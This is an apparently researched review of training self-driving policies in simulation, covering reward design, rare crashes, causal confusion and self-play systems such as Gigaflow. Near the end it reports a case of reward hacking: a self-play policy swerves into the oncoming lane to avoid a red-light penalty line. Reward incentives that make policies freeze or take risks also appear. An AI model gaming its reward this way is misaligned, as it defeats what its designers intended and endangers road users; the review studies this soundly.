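Each player has its own reward. If the others follow fixed habits, the car can treat them as part of its surroundings, and the game reduces to an ordinary decision process. If they adapt to the car, an action that used to work may stop working.

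In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) simulated merging into traffic with cars only 0.5 to 3 m apart. Each simulated driver had a hidden level of cooperativeness that set its chance of slowing to let another car in. A planner that treats the other cars' paths as fixed finds no gap and never moves, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Even perfect predictions of those paths do not solve it, because the gap opens only once the merging car starts to edge across.

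Hidden intentions also affect the choice of learning algorithm, and they make reinforcement learning harder without ruling it out. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that methods that estimate the value of a situation, as Kendall's critic did, rely on the Markov assumption, which other road users may not satisfy. They also show that policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of each action taken on a trip according to the trip's total reward, can work without this assumption.

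Policies trained by imitation have the same difficulty. Codevilla and colleagues tested a policy that received one image and its own speed, so only a pedestrian's posture could show whether they were walking or standing still. *Fail2Drive* tests more directly how policies judge intentions. In one standard CARLA scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the right of way from the policy's car. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, two of the four strongest policies collided noticeably more often, even though one of the two, PlanT 2.0, received exact object positions. Both had apparently learned to predict this behaviour from the type of vehicle instead of its movement.

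### Too few emergencies

A policy trained on empty roads gets no practice braking for pedestrians. Adding ordinary traffic gives it only slightly more, because most encounters need no special response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analysed how such rarity affects reinforcement learning. In their analysis, a normal trip earns a reward between −1 and 1, and a crash, which happens with probability p, earns −r. Crashes then lower the average reward by pr. With a penalty of 1,000 and one crash per million trips, that is 0.001. A reckless policy could make up this loss by completing one more overtaking manoeuvre in every 2,000 trips, if doing so raised that trip's reward from −1 to 1.

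To prevent that, the crash penalty r has to be much larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of a crash on a trip. But the variance of the reward, a measure of how much it differs from trip to trip, grows roughly as pr². For a crash probability of one in a billion and a penalty of a billion, the variance is about a billion, compared with at most 1 if there were no crashes. This variance makes estimates of which actions are better extremely noisy. Any algorithm also needs about 1/p trips on average to encounter one crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that no numerical fix would be enough, and took collision avoidance out of the learned part of their system.

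The rarity of emergencies is mainly a problem for learning on real roads and for removing the last few crashes of a car that already drives very well. A beginner crashes often, which gives it plenty to learn from, as must have happened with the learned policy in Pusse and Klusch's tests. A simulator can also stage as many emergencies as its designers like, and self-play can produce some that nobody scripted.

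Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, extend the point to imitation and other kinds of deep learning. Each training step averages over a batch of samples to estimate the direction in which to adjust the network. If ordinary driving contributes nothing to that direction on average, it only adds noise. Under a further simplifying assumption, which they argue holds best early in training, the variance of an estimate from all the samples is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate from the safety-critical samples alone, where ρ is the share of samples that are safety-critical.

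An earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), gives one in a million as an example of ρ. At that rate, a batch of 120 samples, the size Codevilla and colleagues used, would contain a critical sample about once in every 8,300 batches. The theorem applies only after a policy has learned to keep its lane, because until then it can still learn plenty from ordinary driving. The theorem implies that each improvement in safety makes the next one harder to learn.

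The obvious remedy is to train only on the critical samples, which first have to be identified. Liu and Feng note that crash recordings are not enough. Training also requires near misses, so that it can compare what worked with what did not.

Kendall's system had a mild version of this remedy. It replayed stored steps more often when the critic's estimate for them had been badly wrong, which favours surprising events. But it could replay only events that had happened and were still stored, and the safety driver's undo command deleted the episodes that other drivers had interrupted.

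### Leaving the familiar path

Small errors compound in imitation learning because the policy gets into situations that differ from those in the recordings, a mismatch researchers call covariate shift or distribution shift. Suppose the policy issues a wrong command with a small probability ε at each step, and that its first mistake takes it outside what the recordings cover and it never recovers. All the remaining steps are then bad too, so the expected number of bad steps over a drive of T steps is about εT²/2, compared with εT if the policy recovered after each mistake. With one mistake per 10,000 steps and a drive of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 bad steps instead of 0.1.

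A driving policy does far better if it recovers quickly from its errors. On an empty road recovery is fairly easy, because the lane is still in view and there is room to steer back. Near an obstacle there is less room and less time. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the car progressively closer to a construction site and recorded the path it planned. At moderate distances the path went around the site. At closer distances the policy did not steer more sharply, and the planned path ended in a collision. The expert it had learned from always changed lanes in the same way, so the training data held almost no examples of a late, steep lane change.

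Engineers can reduce drift by deliberately recording recoveries. Codevilla and colleagues added noise to their expert's controls while recording, and regarded drift as manageable in practice, so it is unlikely to explain most of the collisions in their NoCrash test.

Reinforcement learning suffers less from drift, but only within the situations that training allows. Kendall's training episodes ended once the car had left its lane and could not recover. Ending episodes early had improved lane-following in the team's simulator, but it also left the policy with almost no experience outside its lane, where a car has to go to get around a parked van.

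### Learning to stay stopped

Even with good recordings, a policy can also mistake something that merely accompanies the correct action for its cause, which Codevilla and colleagues call causal confusion. Their main example is the inertia problem. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while the system records ten frames a second. In about 299 of the 300 frames, the speed is zero and the driver does not touch the throttle. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" gives the correct action for nearly every frame, and the network needs only the car's speed to apply it. To predict the driver's action in the last frame, the network must find the traffic light in the image, which is much harder. A policy that has learned the easy rule stops normally and then fails to set off again.

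Leaving out the speed would remove the shortcut, but the policy would then be unable to tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed, because a single image does not show how fast the car is going.

Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, four times at each size. They counted the routes that failed because the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before the time limit. The share of these failures rose with the hours of data. They blame a lack of variety for the poor returns on extra recordings, and this would also explain the rise. Another 90 hours in the same town add thousands of similar waits but few new reasons for stopping or setting off, so training has more chance to settle on the easy rule of staying still once stopped, while the average error keeps falling. This explanation is plausible,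 but the experiment varied only the hours of data and not the share of waiting in them, so it does not rule out other forms of overfitting to one town.

A partial remedy was to train the same network to also predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual cues, such as free space ahead and the colour of the lights, and to rely less on the measured speed. In the training town, it raised completion by 11 points in regular traffic and 14 in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

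Reinforcement learning is less prone to this error because the policy learns from the results of its own actions, and a car that stays stopped at a green light earns no reward for speed. But if the penalty for a crash is very large and the policy has not yet learned to move safely among other cars, standing still may have the highest expected reward, so the policy can still learn to stay stopped.

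## Training the policy in scripted traffic

The obvious remedy for a policy trained only on empty roads is to train it among other road users. In a simulator, engineers have to add the traffic, include vehicles and pedestrians in the policy's observations, and penalize collisions with them in the reward. They also have to decide how much traffic to include early in training. They usually end the episode on impact so that the policy cannot keep collecting reward after a collision. Most of this work uses scripted traffic, in which the simulated road users follow hand-written rules.

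### Making road users visible

The smallest change adds two numbers to what the policy observes. In *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving*, Agarwal, Arora and Schneider (2021) gave their policy the distance and speed of the vehicle in front if it was within 15 m, both scaled between 0 and 1. With nothing ahead, both inputs were 1, so an empty road resembled a fast vehicle 15 m away. The other inputs described the next few metres of the route, the nearest traffic light and the car's own motion. All the inputs were privileged observations from the CARLA simulator. They are easy to learn from, but include nothing about a vehicle alongside or a cyclist approaching from a side street.

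A map drawn from above can show both. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained a policy called Roach on a stack of such maps, each covering a square about 38 m across and reaching about 30 m ahead of the car. Separate layers showed the road, the planned route, the lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, and traffic lights and stop signs. The vehicle and pedestrian layers showed four moments spanning the previous 1.5 seconds, so the policy could tell a walking pedestrian from a standing one. Zhang and colleagues drew pedestrians at twice their real size to keep the network small, and noted that this should also make the car more careful around pedestrians.

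Agarwal and colleagues trained one version on a richer observation, a compressed overhead map instead of the two obstacle numbers. It took about 12 million steps to reach the performance that the simpler version reached in 6 million. In dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, it completed 79% of routes, compared with 91% for the simpler version.

Learning to drive from camera images is harder still. In *CADRE*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained a perception network on about 315,000 images recorded by CARLA's autopilot, with random errors added to its driving so that some images were taken from bad positions on the road. The network learned to label the parts of each image, recognise the state of the traffic light, and predict the autopilot's steering and throttle. The team then froze the network and trained a policy on its output by reinforcement learning. They tested the policy on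 staged hazards where a stationary vehicle or a crossing pedestrian appeared 20 m ahead and the car had to stop and later drive on.

| Version of CADRE | Vehicle hazards passed | Pedestrian hazards passed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81 of 81 | 76 of 78 |
| Perception trained without driving commands | 75 of 81 | 39 of 78 |
| One training process, with memory | 71 of 81 | 61 of 78 |
| One training process, no memory | 51 of 81 | 51 of 78 |

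Perception trained only on visual tasks handled vehicles nearly as well but failed with half of the pedestrians. As with Kendall's autoencoder, a likely reason is that a pedestrian covers too few pixels to have much effect on visual training, whereas the autopilot's throttle changes sharply when someone steps into the road. Memory of the last eight images helped with both vehicles and pedestrians.

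Sensor choice does not always matter this much. In *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios*, Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues (2020) trained policies to change lanes on a motorway and to drive through roundabouts among vehicles that followed recorded paths. The success rate on lane changes was 79% with an overhead map, 77% with four cameras and 78% with a camera and a laser scanner. On roundabouts the rates were 86%, 89% and 81%, and variation between training runs was large enough to explain the differences.

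### What a collision should cost

Agarwal and colleagues used a reward short enough to write out in full. At each step the policy received

R = u − d − c(250u + 250)

where u is the car's speed, d is its sideways distance from the planned route, and c is 1 if the car collided or broke a traffic-light rule in that step and 0 otherwise. The penalty grows with speed, so a car that can no longer avoid a crash still gains by braking. Collisions ended the episode, as did leaving the lane.

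The weights determine when driving is worth the risk at all. Suppose the speed is in metres per second (the paper gives no unit), the car makes ten decisions a second, and the discount factor is 0.99, the value used for Roach. A car that follows its route at 5 m/s earns 5 per step, which adds up to 500 if it never crashes. A collision at that speed costs 1,500. If the car crashes after n steps, its total is

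500 − 2,000 × 0.99ⁿ

A car parked on its route earns exactly 0. The formula gives less than 0 unless n is at least 138, so driving earns more than staying parked only if the policy can go about 14 seconds without crashing. An untrained policy in heavy traffic cannot do that, so the easiest way for it to earn more is to stop moving.

The same weights set how much risk a trained policy should take. Waiting three seconds behind an obstacle loses about 130 of the 500. Driving on loses 2,000 if it ends in an immediate crash, counting the lost future reward. If the chance of a crash is below 130/2,000, or 6.5%, driving on earns more reward on average. A careful human driver would not accept anything near that risk to save three seconds. Lowering the threshold to one in a million would require a penalty of about 130 million, which would bring back the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described.

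Zhang and colleagues got around this by making it free to wait. Roach's main reward was

1 − |s − s*|/6

where s is the car's speed in metres per second and s* is the desired speed, which is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls to 0 as the car approaches an obstacle. A car standing behind a stopped van therefore earns as much as one driving well on an open road. Smaller terms subtracted 0.5 for each metre from the lane centre, the heading error in radians, and 0.1 for any noticeable change of steering. A crash cost only 1 + s, or seven steps of perfect driving at full speed. That small penalty sufficed because the crash also ended the episode, and with it up to 100 points of future reward.

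Even with this reward, a standard version of the learning algorithm produced a policy that stood still, probably because standing still could earn more than unskilled driving. On a clear road, a stationary car earns 0. A policy early in training that drives at 1 m/s earns 0.17 for its speed but loses 0.2 if it is 20 cm off centre and steering jerkily. Roach's reward included a penalty of 1 for standing still for more than 90 seconds, but discounting over 900 steps reduces it to about 0.0001.

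Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by changing how the policy explored. When an episode ended in a collision or a run red light, training pushed the policy's last 100 decisions towards braking. When it ended because the car had stood still for too long, training pushed them towards accelerating. They also drew actions from a probability distribution with fixed limits, which also helped. Policies with only one of the two changes could learn to drive, but some runs without the exploration rule still collapsed.

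A drawback of Roach's reward is that a hand-written obstacle detector determines when the desired speed falls. The detector scanned a sector of about 40 degrees in front of the car. Zhang and colleagues report that Roach slowed for vehicles in neighbouring motorway lanes, which the detector had counted as obstacles in training. They also report that it tended to collide after right turns, because the sector missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right. In those cases, the policy earned full reward for driving at full speed until it collided.

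A reward can also be too coarse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in Amazon Web Services DeepRacer* compared seven combinations of reward, sensors and learning algorithm on small simulated cars that had to avoid obstacles. In its baseline, the avoidance part of the reward halved when an obstacle in the same lane came within 0.8 m and dropped again at 0.5 m and 0.3 m. Between those distances it was flat, so steering slightly further away did not increase the reward. A continuous version rose steadily between 0.25 m and 0.5 m from the nearest obstacle, and the study found that it guided the car better and allowed finer corrections. Under two of the rewards, the study also replaced the pair of cameras with one camera and a laser scanner, but it attributes the main differences to the reward and the algorithm. Completion rates again hid the crashes. In two trials of what appears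 to be the baseline, the car completed 100% of the course but crashed 26 and 16 times.

### Scores in dense traffic

NoCrash allows a rough comparison of these policies. The scores are the percentages of dense-traffic routes that policies complete in familiar weather, both in Town 1, where they normally train, and in Town 2, which is normally new to them.

| Policy | Observation | Pedestrians present | Town 1 | Town 2 | Trained in Town 2 |
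|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | exact numbers | no | 95 | 91 | no |
| Roach, as published | exact map | yes | 91 | 83 | yes |
| Roach, retrained in 2026 | exact map | yes | 73 | 65 | yes |
| PlanRL | exact map | yes | 92 | 80 | yes |
| CADRE | camera | yes | 82 | 61 | no |

The top score comes from the easiest version of the test, in which Agarwal and colleagues left out pedestrians because of limitations in their version of the simulator. This removed most of the road users. By Zhang and colleagues' count, pedestrians make up 250 of the 350 road users in dense traffic in Town 1 and 150 of the 220 in Town 2. Agarwal and colleagues also took their rivals' scores from other papers, in which the rivals had to deal with pedestrians.

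The result is still impressive for a policy trained from scratch, without demonstrations. It trained for 16 million steps, about 18 days of simulated driving, among 70 to 150 vehicles. In Town 2, about 5.6% of its dense-traffic routes ended in a collision. Those routes average about 360 m, so it collided roughly once every 6 km, at a top speed of 20 km/h.

Roach trained for 10 million steps in six towns, which took about a week on one computer. Across 76 longer routes, it beat CARLA's autopilot 85 to 78 on a score that also counts broken traffic rules, largely because the autopilot often ran red lights. The two had similar success rates, at 72% and 75%. In a slightly less crowded version of Town 2, Roach hit other vehicles about a quarter as often as the autopilot, but it hit a pedestrian about once every 9 km, while the autopilot hit none.

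*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept Roach's map, reward and training method but changed the policy's output. The policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways offset from the route instead of steering and pedal commands. A separate planner turns these into a smooth one-second path that the car can physically follow, and a conventional controller drives the car along it. Across the 76 longer routes, PlanRL completed 67% and the retrained Roach 59%.

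The retrained Roach did much worse than the published one. On the 76 routes, where the published figure was 72%, the test had probably become harder under a different version of the simulator. The autopilot, which involves no training, fell by a similar amount, from 75% to 61%, so chance in training is probably not the reason for Roach's drop there. On NoCrash, the autopilot lost only 4 points in each town, while Roach lost 18. Zhang and colleagues had reported the best policy from all their training runs, which may account for some of that difference. PlanRL's lead over Roach on NoCrash may therefore be due as much to one round of retraining as to the planner.

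The collision counts support that caution. On the 76 routes, PlanRL and Roach hit other vehicles equally often, 0.31 times per kilometre, though PlanRL got stuck less. When Lim and colleagues added a hand-written emergency braking rule to each policy, both rates fell to 0.14, which is evidence that the learned braking was lacking. They nevertheless conclude that PlanRL brakes well enough without the rule, because its success rate rose by only 3 points. The rule also made PlanRL get stuck more often and complete less of its routes.

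CADRE's figures are the most relevant to a real car, because it drove from a camera image. It handled nearly every staged hazard but completed only 61% of dense routes in Town 2, and 52% when the weather was also new. Stopping for one pedestrian who appears 20 m ahead on an otherwise quiet road is evidently much easier than driving a few hundred metres through crowded streets.

Zhang and colleagues used Roach, a policy that needs exact positions, to teach a policy that drives from camera images. Roach labelled the situations that the student drove into, including its mistakes, which reduces the drift common in ordinary imitation. In Town 2, in new weather and dense traffic, the student completed 78% of routes, compared with 28% for a similar student that learned from the autopilot. Some of that gap came from a rendering fault that turned reflections in puddles into black patches, which the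 autopilot's student mistook for obstacles.

There are fewer published comparisons on CARLA's newer, harder tests. Lim and colleagues describe Think2Drive, a 2024 system, as strong on the second version of the CARLA Leaderboard. It learns a model of how traffic scenes develop and trains its policy inside that model, which is much faster than running the simulator. Lim and colleagues left it out of their experiments because its code is not public, and they have not yet tested PlanRL on the newer benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also has to compete there with PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that has the same exact information and can already complete all of the second version's scenarios, with settings tuned separately for different scenarios.

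### Easy roads first, or traffic from the start?

A curriculum is a training schedule that starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones as the policy improves. For driving, it might begin with an empty road until the car completes most of its routes, then add ten vehicles, then fifty, then pedestrians. Agarwal's reward gives a reason to expect this to help. A beginner in dense traffic crashes long before its 14 seconds are up and learns that parking earns more reward, whereas a policy that can already follow a road has an incentive to keep moving when the first vehicles appear.

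The policies in the table did not train that way. Agarwal and colleagues had at least 70 vehicles in every episode. In Town 1, Roach trained with a random number of vehicles, from 0 to 150, and of pedestrians, from 0 to 300, so some streets were nearly empty even early in training. Zhao and colleagues came closest to a curriculum. They cut 25 long routes into 112 short ones, staged vehicle and pedestrian hazards along them, and restarted the car from wherever it had failed. This gave the policy far more practice at difficult moments, much as Liu and Feng recommend, but the team reports no run without these measures, so it is unknown how much they helped.

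None of these papers directly tests whether a policy that can already follow a road learns to drive in traffic faster than a new one. The nearest evidence concerns policies that first learned by imitation. Agarwal and colleagues list the scores of CIRL, a 2018 system that refined an imitation policy with reinforcement learning, next to those of an imitation policy from the same year. On empty roads in Town 1, CIRL completed 93% of trips and the other policy 86%. With traffic added, CIRL completed 82% and the other policy 83%. In Town 2, CIRL led by 13 points on empty roads and 3 in traffic. The refinement seems to have improved road-following but done little for dealing with other vehicles, although the scores come from separate papers and from the older test that let a car continue after a collision.

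CADRE's results are more encouraging. Its perception network, which had also learned to predict steering and throttle, completed 39% of dense routes in Town 2 when driving by itself. The policy trained on top of it by reinforcement learning completed 61%. But this policy learned to drive from scratch. It inherited only the ability to recognise things in an image, which the network had learned from recordings that included traffic.

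A policy trained on an empty road would bring less useful experience. It would be able to steer, which is the quickest part to learn, but it would have no training in responding to vehicles and would have learned that full speed earns full reward. Folkers's parking-lot policies suggest that this need not be a serious handicap when the observation treats a parked car like the edge of the road, but with a camera it probably is. A fair test would give both policies the same total number of training steps, spend some of one policy's steps on an empty road, and count collisions over several training runs. Until somebody does this, the main reason to adapt a road-following policy is to avoid the parked-car trap, which Zhang and colleagues avoided without any pre-training.

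### Situations the training left out

A policy that encounters obstacles throughout its training can still fail when they are in new places. Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, trained a policy on a simulated 4.7 km highway loop with 17 barricades. The policy received the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge in 288 directions, and was rewarded for matching the speed and lane position of a human driver who had driven the same loop. A version trained on varied samples of the human's driving avoided all the barricades on a different road, where they were in new places.

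On another new road, the same policy failed to avoid barricades on sharp bends, though Emuna and colleagues do not say how often. Its training road had both bends and barricades, but no barricades on sharp bends. The test was easier than driving on a public road, because nothing moved and the policy had a precise view in every direction. The failure suggests that designers have to vary the position of obstacles together with the shape of the road. The number of combinations grows quickly once weather, speed and the behaviour of other people vary too.

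Scripted road users cause a subtler problem, because a policy learns whatever works against them. Osiński and colleagues give the example of simulated drivers who always put safety first and react faster than a person could. The best way to change lanes among such drivers is to do it immediately and ignore everyone else, since they will always give way. A policy that learned this would have a perfect record in the simulator but be dangerous on a motorway. This is an argument, not a measured result, but it follows directly from how reinforcement learning works, and the failure of the overtaking policy against unfamiliar levels of aggression supports it.

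Osiński and colleagues avoided scripts by replaying real traffic. They rebuilt more than 60,000 recorded scenes in CARLA, replaced one driver in each with the policy, and had the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Every scene has a solution, because the original driver found one. But the replayed vehicles cannot react to the policy, for example by braking or opening a gap when it edges across, so it gets no practice at negotiating. The researchers considered training the other drivers as well, but saw a circular problem, because training realistic drivers requires realistic drivers in the first place.

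## Self-play: learning to drive among copies of oneself

Self-play avoids the circular problem that deterred Osiński and colleagues from training the surrounding traffic, because it starts with no competent drivers. One policy controls every vehicle in the simulation, each with its own destination and view of the road, and is trained on the experience of all of them. The same method has produced programs that play Go and chess better than any human. Self-play needs no recorded traffic and, in its purest form, no scripted traffic. The resulting drivers cope well with one another, but it is much less clear how well they would cope with people.

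### One policy in every car

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied the method to driving on a very large scale, using a simulator called Gigaflow. Gigaflow represents each vehicle as a rectangle and the road as a set of four-sided patches. It draws no images, so it only has to move the rectangles and check whether any overlap or leave the road. On eight graphics processors it ran 38,400 worlds at once, with between 1 and 150 vehicles in each. The worlds used eight CARLA maps with 136 km of road in total, which the team stretched, skewed and mirrored into 128 variants.

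During training, the simulator places vehicles at random and gives each one a destination, often with waypoints along the way. Every 0.3 seconds, the network receives each vehicle's observation and outputs changes to that vehicle's acceleration and turning. After every 128 steps, the training algorithm updates the network, and the new version controls every vehicle.

The policy receives privileged observations, which give the exact position, size, heading and speed of up to 20 nearby road users, along with the road layout and the traffic lights. The observations don't include where the others are going, so the policy has to drive without knowing their intentions, as a car must when approaching a pedestrian at the kerb.

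The traffic changes as the policy learns. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested successive versions on a highway where an obstruction closed all lanes but one. After 100 million steps (a step is one decision by one vehicle), the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and avoided each other, but only those in the rightmost lane got past the obstruction. Every vehicle got through reliably only after about 100 billion steps. The policy therefore learned to follow the road and to avoid other vehicles at about the same stage. Only about one training world in 150 had a single vehicle.

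A complete run took a trillion steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving. It finished in under ten days and cost under $8,000, based on the team's estimate of less than $5 per million km.

Most of that experience was uneventful, which is the difficulty Liu and Feng described. For each step, the algorithm estimated how much better or worse the action had turned out than the critic had predicted. It discarded the steps where the difference was close to zero, about 80% of them, and learned from the rest. In a smaller experiment, a version without this filter levelled off at a clearly lower score on one CARLA benchmark.

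The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward three and a half minutes away still counted for half as much as an immediate one. This removes most of the incentive to run over a pedestrian that came with Kendall's factor of 0.9. Some incentive to hurry remains, and the team capped red lights at 10 seconds in training so that running them would never increase the policy's total discounted reward.

### Cautious and reckless drivers

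A driving policy that meets only skilled copies of itself in training could come to depend on their skill, because better drivers avoid collisions that the policy would otherwise have caused. Self-play in chess lacks this weakness, since a better opponent is simply harder to beat.

Gigaflow counters this by giving each vehicle its own reward weights, drawn at random for each episode. The reward for a collision, for example, is

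−(α + 0.1v)

where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. Reaching a waypoint earns 1. At 10 m/s, a collision costs a vehicle with α = 0 only as much as it earns from one waypoint, while a vehicle with α = 3 loses four times as much. Other random weights cover leaving the road, harsh braking, running red lights and driving against the direction of the lane.

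Each vehicle's reward weights are part of its observation, so a single network learns a range of driving styles. It drives cautiously when the penalties in its inputs are heavy and takes more risks when they are light. A vehicle cannot see other vehicles' weights, so any car it meets may be one that runs red lights or, occasionally, drives against the traffic.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also deliberately included some bad drivers. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The network learned from the experience of the vehicles around these drivers, but not from the bad drivers' own.

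### Gigaflow's scores on three benchmarks

After training, the team tested a single policy on three benchmarks without adapting it to any of them. CARLA's Longest6 uses long simulated city routes. The second, val14, uses short scenes from nuPlan, a collection of human driving recorded in four cities. The third, Waymax, is a simulator that the robotaxi company Waymo built around its own recordings.

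| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow | Best other system compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Longest6 | driving score, 0 to 100 | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan val14 | driving score, 0 to 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

The other system on CARLA was a rule-based program with the same exact information about other road users. On Waymax, Gigaflow's policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided only five of the collisions. They attributed most of the others to erratic simulated drivers or to scenes that began with vehicles already touching. The developers were judging their own system, though they published videos of the failures.

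The paper's abstract overstates the test by describing the recorded scenes as driving "amidst human drivers". In nuPlan and Waymax, the other vehicles started where real ones had been, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model then set their speeds to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead, so no human decided whether to let the policy in. nuPlan's scoring also ignores red-light violations, so a high score there is not evidence that the policy obeys signals. CARLA's scoring does count them, but the policy had trained on altered versions of the maps of the towns where it was tested.

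### Why 17.5 years between incidents is not a road figure

In a separate test, Gigaflow's policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, before a vehicle hit something or left the road. The conditions were favourable, since the same network drove all 50 vehicles in each world, with the heaviest collision penalty and other settings for conservative driving. The team also removed the random variation in how vehicles responded to commands, made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side, and let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three. Every vehicle was at least 2 m long and 1.5 m wide, so the test included no pedestrians.

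Above all, the policy drove among drivers that behaved exactly as it did. If one copy pulled out expecting the next to slow down, the next had learned from the same experience and did slow down. Each run lasted at most ten minutes, and the 17.5 years is the combined driving time of many vehicles over many runs. The test shows that 50 independent simulated drivers can share a road network with very few incidents, which makes Gigaflow useful as a traffic simulator, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present it. They also cite the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but those drivers shared the road with strangers, in all weather, and without knowing every vehicle's exact position. They state that they worked entirely in simulation and that claims about real roads must wait until the policy can be transferred to them.

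### Rebuilding the method for Tartu

The most informative check on Gigaflow is *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), by researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia who want to run a self-play policy on a real car in their city. They rebuilt the method with PufferDrive, a public simulator of the same simplified kind, and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They used similar random reward weights, roadside parked cars and pedestrians who crossed on fixed paths. The better of their two networks, a transformer, trained on 57 years of simulated driving and had about a tenth as many adjustable weights as Gigaflow's.

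They also varied the strength of each vehicle's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, and hid this from the policy. Policies trained without the variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently from those in PufferDrive.

On CARLA the transformer collided about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy but broke far more traffic rules. In the table, collisions and violations are counts per kilometre, and the driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions.

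| Benchmark | Policy | Driving score | Vehicle collisions | Red lights run | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Tartu | 29 | 0.02 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Gigaflow | 93 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LAV | Tartu | 17 | 0.04 | 3.66 | 2.13 |
| LAV | Gigaflow | 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | Tartu | 23 | 0.10 | 2.82 | 0.64 |
| Longest6 | Gigaflow | 92 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

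Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 of the red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. Their training allowed this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction by then.

The remaining 16% were in effect deliberate. The training simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises any vehicle that touches it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, and the policy had learned to swerve into that lane, drive around the line and enter the junction without a penalty. This is known as reward hacking, where a policy collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. If the 110 recordings are typical, these detours alone happened about 0.35 times per kilometre on the Leaderboard routes, far more often than Gigaflow's policy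 ran red lights of any kind. Sisask and colleagues believe that Gigaflow modelled traffic lights similarly, and could not explain why its policy did not learn this detour.

The stop-sign violations have a simpler cause. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in the city, so the team gave no penalty for crossing either kind of line. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, no other vehicle required the car to wait. In 24%, the car did give way, but stopped before or after the sign rather than at it. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

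The policy also depended on others to cooperate. In CARLA, when it tried to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle, both braked and neither the policy nor the scripted driver gave way, so the car stayed stuck. In Waymax it collided in 2.20% of scenes, about five times Gigaflow's rate. Of 56 Waymax failures the team examined, 11% happened because the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. Another 14% happened because a vehicle in front or coming from the side braked and the car ran into it.

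### Stop lines and crosswalks

Sisask and colleagues then tested directly which traffic rules the policy had learned. They built 128 scenes in which a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane. The car turned from the wrong lane in only one of them, though it often changed lanes just one to three seconds before a left turn.

To test giving way, the team built 63 scenes in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The same policy drove both cars, which would have collided if neither had changed speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the side road gave way in only 41% of the scenes. In the other 59%, the car on the main road gave way, though a human driving it would expect the other car to wait. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The two copies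 could dependably settle which went first, but the road markings had almost no effect on how they did so.

The policy had mixed results at crosswalks. It stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at the side of the road to cross. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of the scenes, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count the first two outcomes as yielding, which gives 85%, though a pedestrian might not consider a car passing just behind them to have yielded.

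All of this is consistent with the low collision rates, because the reward penalised hitting a pedestrian but had no term for letting one cross. The policy learned to avoid collisions, and passing behind a pedestrian is a quick way to do so.

### Conventions that people do not share

In a game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy that beats its own copies tends to beat other opponents too. Driving also requires coordination, and there are often several equally good ways to coordinate. Traffic flows smoothly whether everybody keeps to the right or everybody keeps to the left. A reward based only on collisions favours neither, so copies of a policy can settle on any convention as long as they all share it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call the results "alien" strategies in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. A policy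 rewarded only for arriving safely might drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

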